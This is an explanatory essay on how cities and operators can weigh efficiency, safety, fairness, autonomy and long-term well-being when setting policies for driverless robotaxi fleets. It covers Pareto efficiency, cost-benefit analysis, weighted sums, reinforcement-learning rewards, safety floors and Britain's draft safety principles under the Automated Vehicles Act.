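# How to choose policies for driverless fleets when efficiency, safety, fairness, autonomy and long-term well-being conflict

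## What a fleet policy decides and which goods it affects

In a driverless fleet, cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and one company, the operator, directs them all through shared software. The best-known fleets are robotaxis, where a rider hails a car by phone and pays for the trip. Each human taxi driver decides how hard to brake, which fares to take and when to go home. In a driverless fleet, these decisions are made for every car at once by rules in the operator's software, called fleet policies.

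Because one rule covers so many trips, small differences add up. Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. A rule that made each of those rides one minute longer would add more than 8,000 hours a week to riders' travel time. Himmelreich (2020) argues in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* that the risk in any single left turn across oncoming traffic is negligible, but that the designer of a large fleet has to expect a significant number of injuries from all such turns together.

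No policy is best for everyone on every count. Cars that wait where demand is densest reach most riders quickly but leave outlying districts short of service. Cars that drive very gently may hurt fewer people but hold up the traffic behind them. Whoever chooses a policy needs a method for handling such conflicts between goods.

### How large the fleets are

Waymo had 4,000 cars and operated in 15 US cities in October 2026. It reportedly aimed to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Ramirez, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*). Its recall filings in November listed 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet (AutoSpies, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*). Tesla had 42 driverless cars registered in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026*, 2026). Registered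 cars are not necessarily in service every day.

Chinese operators work on a similar scale. Pony.ai ran 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aims to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. WeRide reported about 1,300 worldwide in April in *WRD 3.0 Becomes China's First Four-Time Urban Intelligent Driving Champion* (2026). These four fleets total roughly 10,000 cars, though the counts date from different months and exclude Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. Baidu (2026) reports that Apollo Go has reached 30 cities and that its cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter.

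### Four levels of policy

Operators set policy at four levels, which run from the movements of a single car to the map of the whole service.

Driving style covers how closely a car follows the one ahead, how small a gap it will accept and whether it turns left across traffic at all. These choices can pit safety against efficiency. In Himmelreich's example, a car drives around the block to avoid a left turn, which takes longer but lowers the risk. Waymo has instead moved towards efficiency. Chris Ludwick, one of its product directors, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company wanted its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive ones disrupt traffic. The newspaper's reporter said on WRVO (2025) that Waymo denies intending to bend traffic rules.

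More cautious driving is not always safer, however. Another Waymo director, David Margines, argued in SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) that assertive cars are more predictable and, according to company data that SFist had not seen, safer. Better evidence comes from Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Other drivers' mistakes accounted for most of them. When a Waymo car did err, it was almost always too cautious. One stopped in the right lane of a freeway, for example, and an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck. Bolder driving may therefore both save time and prevent crashes up to some point, beyond which the two goals conflict. Nobody has shown exactly where that point is.

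At the next level, dispatch matches cars to requests and routing picks the roads they take. A short cut through a residential street saves the rider a minute but brings residents traffic they never agreed to, so the rider's time conflicts with the residents' say over their own street. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* reports that residents of a cul-de-sac filmed Waymo cars circling through it. When they put up a traffic-calming sign, a dozen or more cars backed up behind it. BGR treats the episode as a malfunction, but a deliberate short cut would put much the same burden on residents, who have no way to object through the app.

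A fleet policy also sets fares and decides where empty cars go. If a car drives from a drop-off to where the next request is likely, the next rider waits less, but the roads carry one more empty vehicle. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the figures that Waymo files with the California Public Utilities Commission. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 percent of the fleet's miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Hubbard offers several possible causes, including a fleet that grew faster than demand and cars moving into new territory, but says that the data cannot separate them. Kara Kockelman, a civil engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, expects about half of robotaxi miles to stay empty. She told Texas Public Radio that this reduces any gain in emissions, cost, congestion or safety. Raising fares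 at busy hours shortens the queue, but partly by excluding people who cannot pay.

The broadest decisions concern where and when the fleet operates, including which districts it serves, whether it uses freeways and when it should stop for storms. In these decisions, safety conflicts with people's ability to get around. In May 2026 Waymo suspended all service in four southern cities because of extreme weather and trouble with floods, and a day later it took its cars off freeways, according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that freeway rides began to return at the end of July. According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's California rides fell from a peak of about 330,000 a week in April to about 288,000 in July and August, then reached 357,000 in September.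 The drop is consistent with the suspensions, though other causes may have contributed.

A decision at one level also changes the options at another. For example, a fleet that stays off freeways makes the same trips on city streets, passing more crossings and homes.

### Five criteria and their stand-ins

Each of the five goods that recur in these conflicts can serve as a criterion for judging a policy. Nobody can measure these goods directly, so anyone who compares policies has to use proxies, which are quantities that track the goods closely enough to be useful.

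Efficiency means getting people where they want to go with little time, money and energy. A convenient measure is the average wait between request and pickup. WeRide, for example, attributes shorter waits to the growth of its Chinese fleet to about 1,000 cars. But this average leaves out the length of the ride and the empty miles that made the short wait possible. It also excludes refused requests, so an operator can improve its average by refusing distant pickups.

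Safety means protecting people inside and outside the car from injury. Its proxy is the number of injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's fleet compares well with human drivers on this type of measure. Not all published figures use it. Hubbard reports 6.0 collisions per million miles for Waymo in California, but the state counts any contact, however slight. Baidu (2026) reported in August that Apollo Go had one airbag deployment for every 14.4 million kilometres. The two figures count different events, so neither can be converted into the other. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warn that differing reporting rules cause a similar problem when comparing driverless cars with human drivers (*Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*).

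Even a uniform injury rate would be an incomplete measure of harm. It does not show the total number of injuries, which doubles if a fleet drives twice as far at the same rate. Empty miles can make the rate look better because an empty car has no passenger to injure. The rate also excludes near misses. Waymo's recall filing lists eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November 2026 without a collision or an injury, yet such incidents helped lead California to bar its cars from freeways, as described in ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Delays to ambulances are not counted either. BGR describes a Waymo car in Austin that blocked an ambulance heading to a deadly shooting.

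Fairness concerns how benefits and burdens fall on different people. The proxy used here is the service rate in the worst-served district, meaning the share of trip requests there that the fleet serves. This highlights people whom a citywide average hides. However, it misses districts that the operator excludes, because nobody there can request a trip. Texas Public Radio reports that in San Antonio, Waymo serves downtown and the north and northeast inside one ring road, while Tesla reaches farther north and offers only limited service south of a highway that crosses the city. The measure also misses differences within a district, such as those between a wheelchair user and a neighbour who can get into any car. Outsiders often cannot calculate it, either. Waymo's California filing covers 6,298 census tracts, but the public version omits the number of trips in each.

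Autonomy here means people's ability to decide for themselves, not a car's ability to drive itself. One rough measure is the number of choices a policy leaves to people, such as whether to ride in a driverless car, which route to take and how fast to travel. In Dubai, a rider who books an ordinary Uber may get an Apollo Go car, and a rider who wants one can select it. Himmelreich suggests letting passengers set some of the driving parameters. A count of choices gives trivial and serious ones equal weight, so choosing the cabin temperature adds as much as refusing the ride. It also tends to include riders' choices but leave out those of pedestrians, who don't use the app. Giving one person a choice can also reduce another person's control. In *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist describes discovering that her teenage niece had spent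 hundreds of dollars on secret rides.

Long-term well-being, the effect of the fleet on how people live over decades, is the hardest of the five goods to measure. A forecast of traffic, transit use and jobs stands in for it. Kockelman expects robotaxis to "mostly cannibalize transit", apart from trips to and from train stations. Claire Sands, Waymo's public affairs manager, calls the cars a partner to transit, and Mass Transit describes a cashback scheme that covers the bus fare of Waymo users who also take public transit within two hours. The same article reports a proposal in St. Paul, Minnesota, to study traffic, parking, job losses among drivers and the needs of disabled people before any robotaxi service begins there.

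Such a forecast can't be checked until the city has already changed. It also omits indirect effects. Fuel taxes pay for much road maintenance in Texas, for instance, and electric fleets don't pay them. There are also harms that none of the five stand-ins captures. In Santa Monica, the beeping and humming of cars at charging lots kept neighbours awake and led to lawsuits, but involved no crashes, long waits or refused trips.

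### The governance layer

The fleet's controller is the software that carries out its policies minute by minute. The governance layer above it consists of the people, laws or software that select those policies, limit them or put a price on them. This layer includes the managers who made Waymo's cars more assertive and the state of California, whose Department of Motor Vehicles approves where and under what conditions the company may operate, as a Waymo filing documents. Cities could also be part of this layer. Kockelman proposes that local governments hire robotaxi companies by competitive contract, which would let them select policies, and that governments charge for miles driven, which would put a price on miles without passengers.

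Himmelreich regards such decisions as collective and holds that a theory of what an individual driver ought to do only partly answers them. People disagree about these decisions for good reasons. Before anyone tries to settle the disagreement, the governance layer can try to identify policies that nobody has reason to want.

### Pareto efficiency

One policy dominates another when it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. In symbols, policy *a* dominates policy *b* when *a*ₖ ≥ *b*ₖ for every criterion *k* and *a*ₖ > *b*ₖ for at least one, where *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are their scores on criterion *k*. A policy is Pareto-efficient when no other available policy dominates it. To apply this test, people only have to agree on which direction is better for each criterion, not on how much safety is worth in minutes.

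Elayan and Kontar (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, applied the test to recorded driving by partly automated cars at four intersections and on a short stretch of freeway in Washington, D.C. They scored each moment from 0 to 1 on safety, efficiency and smoothness of interaction with other traffic. Only 43 moments, or 0.23 percent, were Pareto-efficient. These averaged 0.92 on safety and 0.94 on efficiency, compared with 0.76 and 0.80 for the rest.

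The result suggests, but does not prove, that much everyday driving could improve in several ways at once. The definition compares only options available in the same situation, and a car hemmed in at a busy crossing could not have chosen to be in a better situation on another road. For a governance layer, the relevant comparison is between whole policies for the same city.

### Four policies for one city

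Suppose a city has to choose one of four policies for its driverless fleet. Under Speed-first, the cars drive assertively, stay where demand is densest and give riders many options. Under Coverage-first, they spread across every district and carry riders to the bus lines. Under Caution-first, they drive slowly, avoid difficult turns and stop early in bad weather. Balanced makes moderate concessions on each point. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

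| Policy | Efficiency | Safety | Fairness | Autonomy | Long-term well-being |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Speed-first | 90 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Coverage-first | 50 | 70 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Caution-first | 40 | 95 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Balanced | 59 | 71 | 55 | 53 | 52 |

All four policies in the table are Pareto-efficient, because no policy in the table dominates another. Speed-first has the highest score on efficiency, Coverage-first on fairness and Caution-first on safety, and a policy with the sole highest score in any column cannot be dominated. Balanced leads in no column, but it beats Speed-first on safety, 71 to 50, and beats Coverage-first and Caution-first on efficiency, 59 to 50 and 59 to 40, so none of them dominates it. If an engineer proposed a fifth policy with scores of 45, 65, 80, 45 and 65, the city could drop it, because Coverage-first beats it in every column.

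That outcome depends on which criteria the city includes. If it considered only efficiency and safety, Balanced would dominate Coverage-first, 59 to 50 and 71 to 70, and the city would drop the policy that does most for the worst-served district before anyone had discussed fairness. With all five criteria included, Coverage-first remains an option, and the scores alone are not enough to choose the best policy. Moving from Speed-first to Coverage-first loses 40 points of efficiency and 20 of autonomy, and gains 20 of safety, 60 of fairness and 40 of long-term well-being. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much a point on one criterion is worth on another, if the criteria can be traded against each other at all.

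## Putting every good on one scale

Transport economists and engineers usually settle such trade-offs with numbers. They argue that any choice among Pareto-efficient policies trades one good against another. Suppose a city that cared only about efficiency and safety chose Speed-first over Caution-first. It would gain 50 points of efficiency and lose 45 of safety, so it would be treating a point of efficiency as worth at least nine-tenths of a point of safety, even if nobody had calculated that rate.

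On this view, a city that is going to trade one good against another anyway should state its rate openly and use the same one everywhere. Inconsistent rates waste lives or time. Suppose a fleet's ban on left turns takes up 100,000 hours of riders' time for each injury it prevents, while a stricter storm rule would take up 10,000. Relaxing the ban enough to allow one more injury would free enough time to prevent ten in storms. A city that never compares the two rules has nine more injuries than necessary and saves its riders no time. According to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Mortality Valuation In Policy Assessment*, policymakers too often weigh economic costs against deaths without a consistent method.

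### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis uses money as the common scale. The analyst predicts each difference a policy would make, multiplies it by a price, and subtracts the costs from the benefits. The US Department of Transportation expects this analysis from many grant applicants and asks them all to use the same national prices for deaths, injuries and travel time.

The price for preventing a death is the value of a statistical life, the amount that people would together pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one fewer expected death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their yearly risk of dying by one in 10,000, the value is $10 million, the total they would pay for one fewer expected death among them. The U.S. Department of Transportation stresses in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) that this is a price for reducing risk, not for anyone's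 life. The current figure is $14.2 million in 2025 dollars, or $13.7 million in 2024 dollars, according to the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date.

Travel time also has a dollar value. The Federal Highway Administration's *Bridge Investment Program Benefit-Cost Analysis Tool 1.1.2* lists $21.80 for an average hour of travel and $40.20 for an hour of waiting, walking or changing vehicles. Both are in 2024 dollars, so they can be compared directly with the $13.7 million figure for a prevented death. At $21.80 an hour, preventing one death is worth as much as saving about 628,000 hours of travel, or roughly 72 years of continuous travel.

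The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a $50 million project to separate a road from a railway track. At the existing crossing, seven people have died in ten years, and 1,000 cars a day wait an average of two minutes. Each year, the project would prevent 0.7 deaths, a benefit valued at $9.59 million, and save time worth about $403,000. After discounting, which reduces the value of later effects, ten years of benefits total $57.3 million and costs total $40.8 million, so the project passes. Preventing deaths accounts for about 96 percent of the yearly benefit.

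The same prices can test a cautious rule for a fleet. Take the rule that adds one minute to each of 500,000 rides a week, and assume one rider per trip. Over a year, riders lose about 433,000 hours, worth $9.4 million at $21.80 an hour. Dividing by $13.7 million gives 0.69, so the rule pays for itself if it prevents about seven deaths in ten years. Two changes to the assumptions show how much depends on detail:

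- If riders spend the extra minute waiting at the kerb, the cost rises to $17.4 million a year and the rule has to prevent almost 13 deaths in ten years.
- If each slower car also delays one person behind it by a minute, the original requirement doubles to about 14.

Preventing injuries can also justify the rule. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Guidance for Discretionary Grant Programs* (2024) values an average injury crash at $329,500 and an average hour of travel at $21.10, both in 2023 dollars. At those values, the rule would break even if it prevented 28 injury crashes a year and no deaths.

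The method's main strength is that people who disagree about whether a fleet drives too cautiously can check whether the extra minute prevents that many crashes. It may not, since too much caution can also cause crashes, and a rule that caused both crashes and delays would fail whatever price was put on preventing a crash.

Ignoring small changes in travel time might suit a decision about one new road, but it suits a fleet badly because the operator can keep adding rules. Transportation for America, an advocacy group, argues that analysts should ignore time savings below some minimum, since five minutes saved on a commute don't give anyone time for work or a hobby. By that standard, the extra minute in the fleet example wouldn't count as a loss. If an operator adopted ten such rules, riders would lose ten minutes a trip, yet an analyst who assessed each rule separately would record no loss.

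### Where the prices come from

In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a life at the victim's expected earnings. That left out most of what a person's life means to family and friends, and economists turned to what people will pay to be safer. They estimate this from observed choices or surveys.

The best-known studies of observed choices compare wages. Employers have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs, so economists adjust for other differences between jobs and treat the remaining extra pay as the price of the extra risk. In 2013 the department averaged the results of nine such studies to get a value of $9.1 million in 2012 dollars, which it has since adjusted for prices and incomes. Estimates varied considerably. One of the nine was $7.2 million and another was $12.8 million, while the department rejected estimates of $21.7 million and $36.2 million as implausibly high. Workers may also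 misjudge the risks they take, and the risk a construction worker accepts for extra pay may reveal little about the risk a pedestrian would accept from a robotaxi.

Surveys can describe a risk exactly and cover choices that no market offers. However, the answers are hypothetical, and the amounts people say they would pay do not reliably rise in proportion to the risk. Someone who says they would pay $50 to avoid one danger may offer only slightly more to avoid another that is twice as likely, so the two answers imply different values for preventing one death.

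The U.S. Department of Transportation bases its value of time on earnings. An older table in its *VOT Guidance Revision 1* valued an hour of local personal travel at half of hourly earnings and an hour of waiting at full hourly earnings. The department still values an hour of waiting at twice an hour of such travel.

Some of these prices also reflect ethical decisions. Rich people will generally pay more for safety than poor people, but the department uses one value of a statistical life for everyone, whatever their age or income. This single national value removes a reason that fleets could otherwise have to drive more gently in wealthy districts.

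The analysis still isn't sensitive to fairness. An hour saved downtown counts the same as an hour saved in a district that the fleet rarely serves. The department encourages applicants to describe who gains and who loses, but doesn't recommend a way to give some people's gains more weight. The total therefore leaves out fairness, along with other effects that nobody has managed to price.

A government can also stop assigning a monetary value to an effect. In May 2025 the department removed its values for carbon dioxide from the guidance, citing an executive order on energy. A comparison by California's transport department still lists $48 a ton for the state beside a federal value of zero (Caltrans, 2026). A fleet policy's emissions cuts would therefore count as a benefit under California's values but not under the federal ones, even if both governments agreed on how many tons the policy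 saved.

### Weighted sums

A city that wants fairness and autonomy in the total can drop the dollars and choose weights directly. The total score of policy *a* is then

*V*(*a*) = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + *w*₄*a*₄ + *w*₅*a*₅,

where *a*₁ to *a*₅ are the policy's scores on the five criteria and *w*₁ to *w*₅ are their weights, none of them negative and together adding up to 1. The city picks the policy with the highest total. Cost-benefit analysis has the same form, with hours and deaths in place of scores and dollar prices in place of weights. Both methods assume that the goods share a scale, which some philosophers doubt.

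With equal weights of 0.2, Coverage-first wins with 66 points. A city that cares most about efficiency might use weights of 0.5 for efficiency, 0.2 for safety and 0.1 for each of the rest. Speed-first then scores 45 + 10 + 3 + 7 + 3 = 68 and wins. If the city instead gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the rest 0.1 each, Caution-first wins with 76.

| Policy | Equal weights | Efficiency 0.5, safety 0.2 | Safety 0.6 |
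|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Speed-first | 54 | **68** | 52 |
| Coverage-first | **66** | 60 | 68 |
| Caution-first | 57 | 54 | **76** |
| Balanced | 58 | 59.7 | 64.5 |

The facts about the four policies are the same in every column. The method makes the disagreement precise, since anyone who prefers Speed-first can point to the weights that support it, but it doesn't determine which weights are right.

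### Weights inside a learning controller

Engineers also build weighted sums into the software that drives the cars. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a number called a reward after each one. It learns to prefer the actions that bring more reward over time. Designers who care about several goods commonly make the reward a weighted sum of them, which sets the trade-off before any car moves.

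Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, simulated 18 intersections in Colorado Springs where robot cars shared the road with human drivers. There were no traffic lights. Each robot car within 30 metres of an intersection chose either to stop or to go, and the human drivers behind it had to follow suit. The basic reward was

*R* = *r*(own queue) − 0.2 × *r*(unequal queues) − 0.5 × *r*(threat).

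The own-queue term stands for efficiency and rewards a car for going and penalises it for stopping, depending on how long its queue has waited. The second term stands for fairness and grows as the queues on the eight approaches become more unequal. The threat term penalises a car for going when vehicles on conflicting paths are about to enter. A separate safety mechanism overrides any dangerous decision to go, and the controller loses a further point each time.

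When robot cars made up 90 percent of traffic, the average wait was 3.7 seconds. It was 7.1 seconds under ordinary traffic lights and about 5.5 under an earlier learning controller that had no fairness term. The longest period in which at least one approach had average waits above a minute fell to 140 seconds, from 375 under the earlier controller. The safety mechanism blocked 2.9 percent of decisions to go, down from 20.6 percent.

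The safety gain depended on having many robot cars. When they made up 40 percent of traffic, the mechanism blocked 15.7 percent of decisions, compared with 16.5 percent under the earlier controller. At 50 percent of traffic, the figures were 20.7 and 24.0 percent. Blocked decisions are only a proxy for crashes, and the test took place entirely in simulation.

Islam and Li chose the weights through preliminary experiments and report no comparison with other weights. The new controller beat the old one on waiting, fairness and blocked decisions together, which mainly shows that the old one was wasteful. The results don't establish that 0.2 and 0.5 strike the right balance among the goods once that waste is gone. The designers made that judgement for everyone at the intersection, but they published the weights, so a city that disagreed would know what to change.

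### Why a weight needs a range

The effect of a weight depends on the range of the term it multiplies, so those weights don't mean that safety counts two and a half times as much as fairness. The fairness term is the variance of the eight queue lengths, and if each length runs from 0 to 1, their variance can't exceed 0.25. The term can therefore lower the reward by at most 0.05. The threat term runs from 0 to 1 and can lower the reward by up to 0.5, ten times as much.

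The same problem can reverse a city's choice. Suppose the efficiency score in the four-policy example stands for average waiting time, with 100 for no wait and 0 for a wait of 20 minutes. Speed-first, at 90, then means a wait of two minutes, and Coverage-first, at 50, a wait of ten. If an analyst changes the scale so that 0 stands for 40 minutes, the same waits score 95 and 75. With the weights that favoured efficiency, Speed-first now totals 70.5 and Coverage-first 72.5, so the city switches policies. To restore the old ranking, the city would have to double the weight on efficiency relative to the others.

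Ranges often come from whatever data are available. Elayan and Kontar, for example, rescaled each driving measure so that the worst value in their recordings became 0 and the best became 1. One unusually bad moment widens the range and pushes the scores of all the other moments closer together. If that moment were added after a weight had been chosen, the same weight would represent a different trade-off.

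Decision analysts get around this with swing weighting, in which people rate specific changes instead of importance in general. An official imagines a policy with the lowest score in the table on every criterion, then says which criterion they would most like to raise to the highest score in its column. The official gives that change, or swing, 100 points and rates the other swings against it.

Suppose raising safety from 50 to 95 gets 100 points. Raising fairness from 30 to 90 gets 80, efficiency from 40 to 90 gets 60, long-term well-being from 30 to 70 gets 40, and autonomy from 40 to 70 gets 20. Dividing each by the total of 300 gives weights of 0.33, 0.27, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07. The analyst rescales the policies' scores so that the lowest in each column becomes 0 and the highest 100, then applies the weights. Coverage-first ranks highest with 61 points, followed by Caution-first with 52,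 Balanced with 44 and Speed-first with 27.

The official has to think about what each swing would mean for people, which is harder than calling safety "very important" but gives a more useful answer. If a new policy widens one of the ranges, the official has to answer again. A city could instead infer weights from its own past decisions, as economists do from workers' choices, but it would then repeat any mistakes in them. It could also put the weights to a vote. One policy in the table would never come out best, however the city chose its weights.

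### The policy that no weights choose

Balanced doesn't win under any of the weights tried so far, and it can't win under any others. To see why, imagine that the city runs each of the other three policies for a third of the time. If scores average out over time, the rotation compares with Balanced as follows:

| | Efficiency | Safety | Fairness | Autonomy | Long-term well-being |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
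| Rotation | 60 | 71.7 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Balanced | 59 | 71 | 55 | 53 | 52 |

The rotation is better than Balanced on every criterion, so its total is higher whatever the weights. Its total is also the average of the totals for Speed-first, Coverage-first and Caution-first, and at least one of those three totals must be as large as their average. Therefore, for any set of weights, at least one of the three policies has a higher total than Balanced.

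Balanced is nevertheless Pareto-efficient among the four policies. In general, weighted sums can fail to select a compromise that no single alternative dominates, if a mixture of more extreme alternatives would do better on average.

The blind spot also means that a small change in the weights can lead to a very different policy. Suppose the city puts some weight on efficiency and splits the rest equally among the other four criteria. Coverage-first wins when the weight on efficiency is 0.38, but Speed-first wins at 0.39, and the city loses 60 points of fairness. An official who raised the weight gradually in search of a moderate policy would never find one.

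This may still be a defect even if a city can rotate its policies, although an economist could argue that such a city has no reason to want Balanced. Changing the rules every month is easier with software than with thousands of human drivers, and Waymo has taken its cars off freeways and put them back within a few months. Expected crashes might roughly average out over the year, but the other goods are less likely to. A patient who needs a weekly ride to the clinic gains little from a fleet that covers the district one month in three. Households decide whether to keep a car, and transit agencies whether to keep a bus line, based on the service they can count on. Pedestrians and other drivers would have to get used to a new driving style each time the policy changed.

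Running each policy on a third of the cars at the same time wouldn't necessarily produce the averages either, because the gentle cars would hold up the assertive ones. The rotation also leads Balanced by only a third of a point on autonomy and two-thirds of a point on safety, so even a small loss from switching would mean it no longer dominates.

The proof, however, doesn't depend on rotation being possible. A weighted sum will still rank another policy above Balanced, because the averages are only a step in the arithmetic. Whether the city should accept the result depends on whether a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. If raising fairness from 30 to 40 matters more than raising it from 80 to 90, fixed weights misstate what the city values. The department's own pricing of risk has a similar limit. It assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to risk, which holds only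 while the risks are small and fails once the payment takes up a substantial part of someone's income.

### Choosing by the worst score

One way to favour all-round policies is to choose the policy *a* whose lowest score, min(*a*₁, …, *a*₅), is highest. The lowest score is 30 for Speed-first, 40 for Caution-first, 50 for Coverage-first and 52 for Balanced, whose lowest score is on long-term well-being. Under this rule the city chooses Balanced, which it could not do with any set of weights.

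The rule protects whichever good scores lowest and needs no weights, but it doesn't take the other scores into account. Balanced scores 35 points lower than Coverage-first on fairness and 18 lower on long-term well-being, but 9 higher on efficiency, 3 higher on autonomy and 1 higher on safety. The rule ranks Balanced above Coverage-first because Balanced's lowest score is 52 and Coverage-first's is 50. That ranking would hold even if Coverage-first scored 100 on fairness.

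The worst-score rule also depends on the scales even more than a weighted sum does, because it compares scores on different criteria directly. Suppose a stricter forecaster takes 10 points off every policy's long-term well-being. Every policy's weighted sum falls by the same amount, so the ranking by weighted sum stays the same. Under the worst-score rule, however, Balanced's lowest score drops to 42, and Coverage-first wins with 50. Without that reduction, if the city could rotate the other three policies and get their average scores, the original rotation would also beat Balanced under the rule, by 53.3 to 52.

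## Setting minimum standards first and optimising above them

In a weighted sum or a cost-benefit analysis, enough saved time can outweigh any number of injuries. Giving each injury more weight only raises how much time must be saved to outweigh it.

A city that rejects this exchange can set a floor, a minimum score that a policy must reach on one criterion before its other scores count. The city rejects every policy that falls short, then picks the best of the rest by efficiency or some other measure. If the floor is on safety, a fleet must meet it to operate, however convenient its service is.

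The main argument for a minimum standard is that the people who gain from a risky policy are often not the people it endangers. Riders save time and the operator collects the fare, while a pedestrian who never uses the service shares the risk and cannot decline it. For the same reason, a driving examiner fails a reckless learner regardless of how much time the learner would save by driving to work.

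Setting a minimum standard also requires less agreement than weighting all the goals against each other. People who disagree about how many minutes of travel time an injury is worth can still agree that a car that runs red lights should stay off the road.

### Floors in the four-policy example

Suppose the city sets a safety floor of 70 and then chooses the most efficient policy that meets it. Speed-first, with a safety score of 50, fails to meet the floor. The city chooses Balanced because its efficiency of 59 is the highest of the remaining three. At a floor of 75, only Caution-first qualifies, and efficiency falls by 19 points to 40.

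| Safety floor | Policies that meet it | Choice | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 50 or lower | All four | Speed-first | 90 |
| Above 50, up to 70 | Coverage-first, Caution-first, Balanced | Balanced | 59 |
| Above 70, up to 71 | Caution-first, Balanced | Balanced | 59 |
| Above 71, up to 95 | Caution-first | Caution-first | 40 |
| Above 95 | None | None | – |

No set of weights could pick Balanced, but a floor can, because it removes the only policy that is more efficient.

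Once a policy clears the safety floor, though, only efficiency counts. Balanced beats Coverage-first because it scores 9 points higher on efficiency, even though Coverage-first scores 35 points higher on fairness. A city that objects to this result could add a fairness floor of 60, or use equal weights to rank the policies that pass the safety floor. Either change would make Coverage-first the winner.

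With a floor, a small measurement error can also change the choice of policy. If analysts had scored Balanced's safety at 69 instead of 71, the city would have rejected it and run Coverage-first.

### Britain's safety test

Great Britain is building its rules for driverless cars around a minimum standard. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles, and cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement. To pass the legal test, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. Shorter journeys and lower fares don't help it pass. The test doesn't demand perfection, because the Act defines "safely" as to an "acceptably safe standard" and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

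The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that using these vehicles makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

The government published its draft on 17 June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the minimum at the level of a careful and competent driver. That is higher than the average, because average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The draft gives no crash rate for such a driver and instead describes behaviour that officials can test, as people in the department's workshops also tended to do. Its ten principles are that a self-driving vehicle should:

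1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to using the road
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt its driving to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive itself only within its design limits
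10. suit the territory where it will operate.

Under the principle on improving safety for all, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". If a fleet prevented ten injuries among people in cars but caused three among cyclists, total injuries would fall, but the secretary could still object. The draft doesn't give a threshold for "disproportionate", and the word seems to allow some increase.

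The secretary must have "particular regard" to all ten principles, and the draft doesn't rank them, so they are not ten separate minimum standards. For example, a car that can avoid a crash only by crossing a solid line has to break a traffic rule to respond to a hazard. Assessors must then judge whether the car made the right choice.

A fleet could also meet the driver standard without making the roads safer. If its cars caused 20 percent fewer injuries per mile, but empty trips and former bus passengers raised total mileage by 50 percent, injuries would rise by a fifth. The department expects that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will improve safety overall. That is plausible where they replace average drivers, but less so where they add traffic. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation, or CIHT (2026), raised this concern in its response and called for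 officials to judge safety across the whole road network as well as vehicle by vehicle. The secretary must report each year on how the fleet performs against both aims, so officials should learn of a failure, but only after the cars are in service.

### Why the government refused a number and a higher bar

Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport left one out, saying that British trials are too small to yield statistically significant results in the short to medium term. It added that local comparisons are unreliable because danger varies between types of road and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. It also said that collisions can only be counted once the cars have been driving, which is too late to inform the decision to authorise them.

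These are good reasons not to make authorisation depend on a crash rate, but weaker reasons to have no target once a large fleet has driven for some years. The government already has a target of cutting deaths and serious injuries across all roads by 65 percent by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024.

The department also considered a standard above careful and competent driving, but it found no agreed definition of one, and respondents proposed many of the same behaviours for it as for the lower standard. A higher standard would also go beyond international requirements. A week after the draft appeared, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires these systems to perform at least as well as a competent human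 driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

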